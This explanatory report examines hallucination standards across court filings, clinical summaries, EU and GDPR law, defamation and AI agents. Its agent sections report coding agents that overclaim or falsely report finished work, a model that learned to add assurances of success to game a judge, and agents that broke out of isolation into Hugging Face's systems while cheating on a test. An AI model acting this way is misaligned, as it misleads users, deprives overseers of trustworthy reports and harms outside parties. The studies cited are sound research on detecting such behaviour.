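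In 885 of the US cases, the person responsible had no lawyer. Another 587 involved a lawyer, and Vaquill found that the list recorded a professional sanction in only 116 of those, or about 20%. The median amount in lawyers' cases with a dollar figure was $3,000, but the amounts include both penalties and awards of legal fees.

The list also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI or how many false citations went unnoticed. The number of US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Wider use of AI or closer scrutiny by courts could explain the rise.

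The types of error in the list probably reflect what courts find easiest to catch. LawDistrict, a legal document company, analysed 3,609 errors in US cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports that 53% were invented citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases, and 20% were false quotations. A database lookup would catch the invented citations but not the other two types, which make up nearly half of the errors. The true share of those two may be larger, because a court has to read the real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it.

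In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) wrote for another federal appeals court that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in that case contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. The lawyer who signed it had to pay $2,500, partly because she had been evasive about using AI.

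### Can a better legal tool meet the standard?

Magesh and colleagues found that specialist legal research tools gave hallucinated answers to between 17% and 33% of their questions. They ran those questions in 2024, so the figures are history, although in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit knew of no more recent independent data. A lawyer who asked ten independent questions of a tool with a 17% rate would have an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucinated answer:

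1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 84%

At 0.1%, the chance would be about 1%, but the lawyer would still have to check.

Newer tests measure other things. The GDPR test by Das and colleagues covers a research system rather than the products lawyers buy. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI published a comparison of four AI products with lawyers on about 200 legal research questions. The products were accurate on roughly 80% of the questions and the lawyers on roughly 70%. The test didn't include Westlaw's or LexisNexis's tools, and an answer can be inaccurate without being a hallucination.

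Lawyers also can't delegate the check to the system that made the error. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer had put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*, decided in Louisiana in May 2026, a law clerk checked the AI's draft and found false quotations. The lawyer then relied on Claude to repair the brief, and it invented more material (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff*, 2026). A check protects the court only if someone repeats it on the version the lawyer files.

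Judges make the same mistake, with more immediate effect. In a dispute over a Mississippi education law, a federal judge issued a temporary order that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misidentified the parties and included invented excerpts from the law. The judge said a clerk had used AI and called the errors clerical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that an appeals court overturned a later order in the case and gave the case to another judge in October 2026. Appeals can reverse many judicial errors, but they take time, and the order binds the parties in the meantime.

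### Clinical summaries and advice

In medicine, leaving something out can be as dangerous as making something up. Asgari and colleagues (2025) measured both in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Several of them worked for Tortus, a company that sells software for writing up consultations. Doctors checked 450 notes written by a language model against transcripts of the consultations. They graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

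| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Total checked | 12,999 sentences in notes | 49,590 sentences in transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major, as a share of errors | 44% | 17% |

A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission, presumably because much of a consultation doesn't need to be written down. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three quarters of the major errors, so the hallucination rate of 1.47% leaves out most of them. The unit also matters, since 84 major hallucinations in 450 notes is about one for every five notes. These totals combine many versions of the system, including some that did badly, so they don't describe the best version.

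Omissions are also harder to catch by reading the note. A doctor who sees "patient has a penicillin allergy" may remember that the patient never mentioned one. If the patient did mention an allergy and the note leaves it out, nothing in the note reminds the doctor of it. To check for omissions, the doctor has to go back to the transcript or the patient.

*First, Do NOHARM* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests advice rather than notes. It uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for help. Experts rated the benefit or harm of each possible action, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and the researchers compared the recommendations of 31 language models with these ratings. The worst model's advice could have caused severe harm in about 22% of cases. Omissions made up about 77% of the errors. No patient received the advice, so the harm is an expert judgement about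 what could have happened.

A standard that treats silence as safe can miss harmful omissions. A model that recommends only what it is sure of may never invent anything and still fail to recommend an urgent scan. Abstaining can be the right choice in medicine if the model makes clear that a question remains open and that somebody needs to answer it, but the doctor gets no such warning when the scan is just left off a list.

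### Accuracy as a legal duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Other articles require risk management and human oversight. High-risk systems include many medical devices and tools that help judges research or apply the law, but an ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it a medical question.

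The Act therefore allows errors up to some rate, which it doesn't specify. A provider could declare a low error rate for a poor system by choosing a favorable denominator, so much will depend on the standards for measuring it. The duty doesn't apply yet, and no court has had to decide what "appropriate" means for a hallucinating model.

European data protection law sounds stricter, because Article 5 of the GDPR says personal data must be accurate. It also says organisations must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, given the purpose for which they hold it. That qualification makes the rule closer to a duty of reasonable care, with a continuing obligation to fix errors that come to light, than to a demand for zero error.

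Chatbots have trouble complying with this principle. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to the country's regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong birthday for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and couldn't block it without also blocking other information about the person. If the law accepts blocking as a remedy, a model can comply by abstaining, though it will then answer fewer questions.

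A second complaint, filed by noyb in March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, concerned a much more harmful error. ChatGPT had described Holmen, a Norwegian, as the murderer of two of his children. The invented story contained true details, including his home town and the number of children he has, which would have made it more convincing to someone who knew him slightly.

Developers usually warn users that a chatbot can make mistakes. In 2024 a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, called such warnings useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. It reasoned that users are likely to take ChatGPT's output about a person as fact. Its report isn't binding.

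An American court gave similar warnings much more weight in a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The judge held that, given the warnings and the circumstances, a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the statement as fact. The journalist hadn't believed it and quickly established that it was false.

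The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless. Walters argued in effect that releasing a model known to make such errors was itself negligent. The judge replied that this would make a developer liable for any error, however careful it had been. Walters therefore had to show that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care. As a public figure, he also had to meet an even harder test of fault, and he failed both. But *Walters* is one trial court's decision about a false statement that nobody believed, so it is weak guidance for a case in which an employer believes an invented conviction and withdraws a job offer.

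### Which criteria each field applies

Each of these fields has more than one criterion, and the duties fall on different people in different fields. The entries for medicine list what the two studies measured because no single rule covers all clinical use.

| Setting | No fabrication | Error rate | Abstention | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Required of the filed document | No excuse for a false citation | Optional | The lawyer must read every source |
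| Clinical notes and advice | Too narrow, because omissions count | Weighted by possible harm | Unsafe if it hides an open question | A clinician reviews the output |
| High-risk systems under the AI Act | Not required | Appropriate to the purpose, and declared | Not required by name | Human oversight required |
| Personal data under the GDPR | False data need correction or erasure | No fixed limit | Blocking an answer may help | Warnings alone are probably not enough |
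| Defamation, as in *Walters* | Not required | No fixed limit | Not required | Warnings help the developer |

The court's standard is the closest to zero fabrication, but it applies to the lawyer's work after checking. Lawyers can meet it today, however many cases the model invents, if they use methods that long predate language models to find and remove them all before filing. The standard gives less help to people who represent themselves, who often can't afford a lawyer and may not know how to find or read a case.

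### The objection that professionals also err

The Ninth Circuit applies the same rule whether a person or a model invents something, so it asks no more of a lawyer who uses AI than of one who doesn't. For the courts, this mostly answers the natural objection that these standards are unfair to machines because lawyers misread cases and doctors forget to order tests.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of tool matters. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students realistic legal tasks. Students who used a tool that retrieved legal sources produced about as many hallucinations as those who worked without AI, while those who used a reasoning model without retrieval produced more. A firm could reasonably prefer the retrieval tool, but it would still have to check the citations in every student's work before filing it, including work done without AI.

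The objection is stronger in medicine. In *First, Do NOHARM*, the best models gave safer recommendations than generalist doctors. Asgari and colleagues report that, with better prompts, their system made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes written by people. If a patient's alternative is a tired doctor with ten minutes, refusing to use a model until it makes no errors could cause more harm than it prevents. The model has to be compared with the care the patient would otherwise get, including omissions and the severity of errors on both sides.

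Adding a doctor's review also may not make a good model safer. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in five cases out of 100. A reviewing doctor corrects three of the five, but also replaces four good recommendations with harmful ones. Six patients out of 100 now get harmful advice instead of five. Hospitals therefore need to measure errors after review as well as the model's own. Looking up a citation rarely carries this risk, because a lawyer who finds a real case in the database has no reason to replace it with an invented one.

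## What use by agents requires

A chatbot's false answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent acts on its own statements, so an early hallucination can become the premise for every later step in a task.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user asked to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said this ensured they would exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, and the agent noticed this only when the user challenged it. A second agent working from the first one's notes would have relied on tables that didn't exist.

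### The compounding argument

Yann LeCun's argument that small errors compound fits agents better than chatbots. Suppose each step of a task has a probability e of going wrong, independently of the others, and no later step can repair an error. Then n steps all succeed with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
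| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In LeCun's version, each step is a single token, and e is the chance that the token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. In posts quoted on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he accepts that training can lower e but denies that it can remove the problem. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, he concluded that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual".

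*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that the same formula makes small improvements valuable. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a one-step test, but it increases the number of steps the model can complete with an even chance of success from about 69 to about 693.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that a model can't recover from them. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. If the error rate e is zero in half of all runs, perhaps because the task is familiar, and 2% in the other half, the average is still 1%, but a run of 100 steps succeeds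 57% of the time instead of 37%.

Recovering from errors makes a bigger difference. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and a 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time. Errors still compound, but more slowly. At 1,000 steps the success rate falls to about 37%, the same as for a 100-step run without repairs.

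An agent that can also return to old mistakes does better. Miranda's alternative model has two states, on track and off track. If an agent on track slips with probability e at each step, and an agent off track gets back with probability r, then late in a long run it is on track with probability

r / (e + r)

With e at 1% and r at 9%, this is 90%, whether the run has 100 steps or 10,000. Errors that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, still compound.

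### How well agents recover

Measured recovery rates can be far below 90%. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of using software tools over several turns. The model made at least one error in 79% of its runs on BFCL-v3 and 96% of its runs on τ²-bench. It later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps, and it fixed every error in only 14% of the runs that had any. With a 1% error rate per step and 19% recovery, a 100-step run would succeed 44% of the time, not much better than with no recovery. Leading models probably do better. A language model identified the errors, so the figures include its misjudgments.

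A more accurate model doesn't necessarily fix a larger share of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three older models that tried to correct their own answers without outside help. GPT-3.5 was initially right 66% of the time and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model was initially right 94% of the time and fixed only 16.7%. The strongest model still finished with about 5% of its answers wrong, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5, and its initial errors were presumably harder to spot.

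*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes self-conditioning, in which a model that sees errors in its own earlier output becomes more likely to make others. Models could fail at long tasks even when they had the full plan and only needed to carry it out. Further errors make recovery harder, though they don't affect the chance of a flawless run, which the first error has already ruled out.

To recover fully, an agent has to find the false premise, not only its consequences. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models judged each step of agents' runs. On the longest quarter, their ability to locate the first error fell more than their accuracy on individual steps did. They also tended to miss small factual errors in long messages, where many hallucinations are likely to be.

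*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) instead divides a task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors at each one. For example, if three independent attempts at a step are each wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong at most 0.03% of the time, and 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time. This approach requires a task that can be divided that finely and attempts that don't share the same false belief.

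### Half the time or four times in five

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how agents perform on long tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time people took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way.

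In May 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about three hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at four hours. A user could give this agent two working days of software work if they can easily recognise and discard failed attempts, but should give it half a day's work at most if they need four successes in five.

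These horizons measure task failure of every kind, so they aren't hallucination rates. An agent may misunderstand the assignment, choose a bad design or run out of computing budget without stating anything false. It may also complete a task after several hallucinations that it caught in time.

The horizons do allow a rough test of the compounding formula. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks should succeed on 16-hour tasks with probability

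0.8^(16/3) ≈ 30%

With Naam's four hours, the formula predicts 41%. The measured figure is 50% or more, so success seems to fall more slowly with task length than predicted. The test is rough because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its tasks, and because the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes.

Many uses need more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending Mythos Preview's curve gives a 99% horizon of between four and ten minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of two and 30 minutes. The extrapolated horizon falls within this range, where METR's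 curve fits badly.

Results on real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, assignments that look finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

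*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, published on 20 November, which include longer and more open-ended tasks than before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. When models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A false premise is also harder to catch in work that requires judgement, because no test fails and no error message appears.

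### The same task several times

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent succeeds on every task half the time, or that it always succeeds on half the tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of them.

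Whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or at random matters to anyone who wants to give it the same job every week. Suppose agent A always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the others, while agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. For a task picked at random, the chance of ten successes in ten runs is 80% for A but only 11% for B. A few trials show which jobs A can do, whereas B still has a 20% chance of failing at a job it has done well nine times.

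### What agents make up

Some hallucinations are particular to agents because they concern the agent's own actions or what its tools returned. An agent may report a result it never obtained, or say that tests passed when it didn't run them.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) reviews the evidence on agents that carry out research and write papers. In the MLR-Bench benchmark, coding agents produced experimental results that were fabricated or otherwise invalid in about 80% of the cases that its researchers inspected. In another study, most of the 114 integrity failures involved work that agents had claimed but not done, or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The paper itself is about misattributed numbers, which appear in the records but which the agent attaches to the wrong thing.

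Agents also try to use software packages that don't exist. HalluHard counts these errors in Claude Opus 4.5's 29% hallucination rate on programming questions with web search. An agent that tries to install an invented package normally gets an error message and can choose another, so the agent discovers many of these errors. It gets no such message if an attacker has registered a package under the invented name.

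False reports of finished work are common too. Yang and colleagues randomly sampled real conversations between developers and coding agents, selected one report from each where they could, and checked 435 reports against the agents' records. In 37% of the reports, they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't establish. A missing test alone didn't count.

Of 339 classified claims from cases in which an agent admitted the error after a user challenged it, about 69% overstated success, for example by announcing that a feature worked when the records didn't show this. Dealing with a case took an average of 4.3 further user messages and about 13 minutes of agent time. These figures exclude cases that no user noticed.

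In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately agents report the scope of their work. They gave twelve models five tasks, such as checking mathematical proofs or auditing the security of a billing service, and ran each task 20 times. All the files fitted into the models' context windows, so the agents could have read everything. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it, which is a lenient standard.

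| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Agents left files unopened in 68% of all runs, and in 80% of those they misled the user by claiming a full review or by not mentioning the unopened files. Grok 4.6 made few explicit false claims, but it did not mention the unopened files in more than half of its runs. Claude Opus 5 opened every file in 39 of its 100 runs. It did each task 20 times, and 39 is not a multiple of 20, so on at least one task it must have opened every file in some attempts but not in others.

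The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from hallucination. They judge hallucinations against the input or knowledge of the world, and overclaims against the agent's own record of its actions. Under the broader definition used here, a false claim to have read a file is also a hallucination. An agent that doesn't mention that it skipped the file may mislead the user just as badly, but it hasn't made a false statement. Most of Grok's misleading reports are omissions of this kind, so a count of hallucinations would miss them.

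AI companies acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's behaviour and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding. Smyth and colleagues also cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes. That figure is a share of the episodes in which something went wrong, not of all sessions.

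Training may encourage such reports, much as accuracy scores encourage guessing. Yang and colleagues note that models used as judges can rely on confident closing language as a sign of success. In one case they cite, a model trained to predict what tools would return learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from the judge but not its accuracy.

### Wrong actions without false statements

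An agent can cause harm without hallucinating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The break-in was unauthorised whether or not the agents described it truthfully. Hallucination is part of the cause when an agent deletes a folder because it falsely believes the user approved the deletion, but better factual accuracy won't help if the agent deletes the folder knowing that the user forbade it.

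Researchers disagree about whether errors of choice count as hallucination. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 everyday decisions in which the tempting option broke a constraint in the question, such as the need for a vehicle. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues call such an error hallucination even when the model has the relevant fact, while Liu and colleagues would call it a planning error. The distinction affects the remedy for an agent's user, because a second check of the facts will catch a false premise but not a bad decision based on true premises.

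### The four criteria for agents

For an agent, no fabrication means never inventing an observation, a tool result or a report of work. Developers can enforce part of this from outside the model, for instance by having a program copy test results from the log into the report. As with a filter for court citations, this guarantees only that the result exists, so the agent can still present a pass on last week's code as a pass on today's.

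The error rate that matters is the number of undetected false premises and false reports per completed task. Suppose an agent reports that it has finished 100 tasks, but an inspection shows that it finished 90. It made 30 false claims along the way, including the ten false reports of completion, and other checks caught 21 of the 30 before anyone relied on them. The rate is 9/90, or one undetected falsehood for every ten completed tasks. Someone other than the agent has to count the completed tasks, because the agent's false reports would raise the total to 100 and lower the rate to 9/100, making the agent look more reliable.

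Abstention becomes stopping to ask. Asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × H > A

where p is the chance that the premise is true, H the cost of acting on it if it is false, and A the cost of the interruption. If asking takes five minutes, an agent shouldn't ask about the name of a draft file when a mistake would take two minutes to fix. If it might overwrite a customer database that would take 50 hours to rebuild, it should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure. An agent that asks at all 100 steps leaves the user with little benefit from delegating the work.

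Asking also depends on the agent recognising its doubt, and the one that repaired the database seems to have had none. When a fact is available in the system, looking it up takes less effort than asking and depends less on the agent's confidence. An agent can also abstain in its final report by saying what it didn't do. In Smyth and colleagues' test, agents admitted the gap in only about a fifth of their incomplete reviews.

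For agents, verification means checking the state of the system before an irreversible step. Suppose an agent has to move files to a new server and delete the originals. A program should first count the files on the new server and compare their contents with the originals. It should do this immediately before the deletion, because another agent may have changed something since the last check.

Suppose a run contains five irreversible steps, each of which depends on a premise that is false 1% of the time. About 5% of runs will then do permanent damage. If checks catch 90% of the false premises, the share falls to about 0.5%.

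Checking an agent's report against its records is easier than checking it against the state of the system, but it proves less. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares reports with the preceding records. It scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. Such a detector can show that the agent never ran the tests. But a record that the agent ran a command to create tables doesn't prove that the tables exist. Confirming that requires querying the database. Similarly, when an agent delegates work to others, a record of what they claimed doesn't prove that the claims are true. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

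Checking the state of the system won't catch a false explanation, one of the four types of error Yang and colleagues found in agents' reports. If a server recovers after a restart, an agent may report that its code change fixed the fault. The server is running either way, so the check passes, and the next person or agent to work on the problem starts from the wrong cause.
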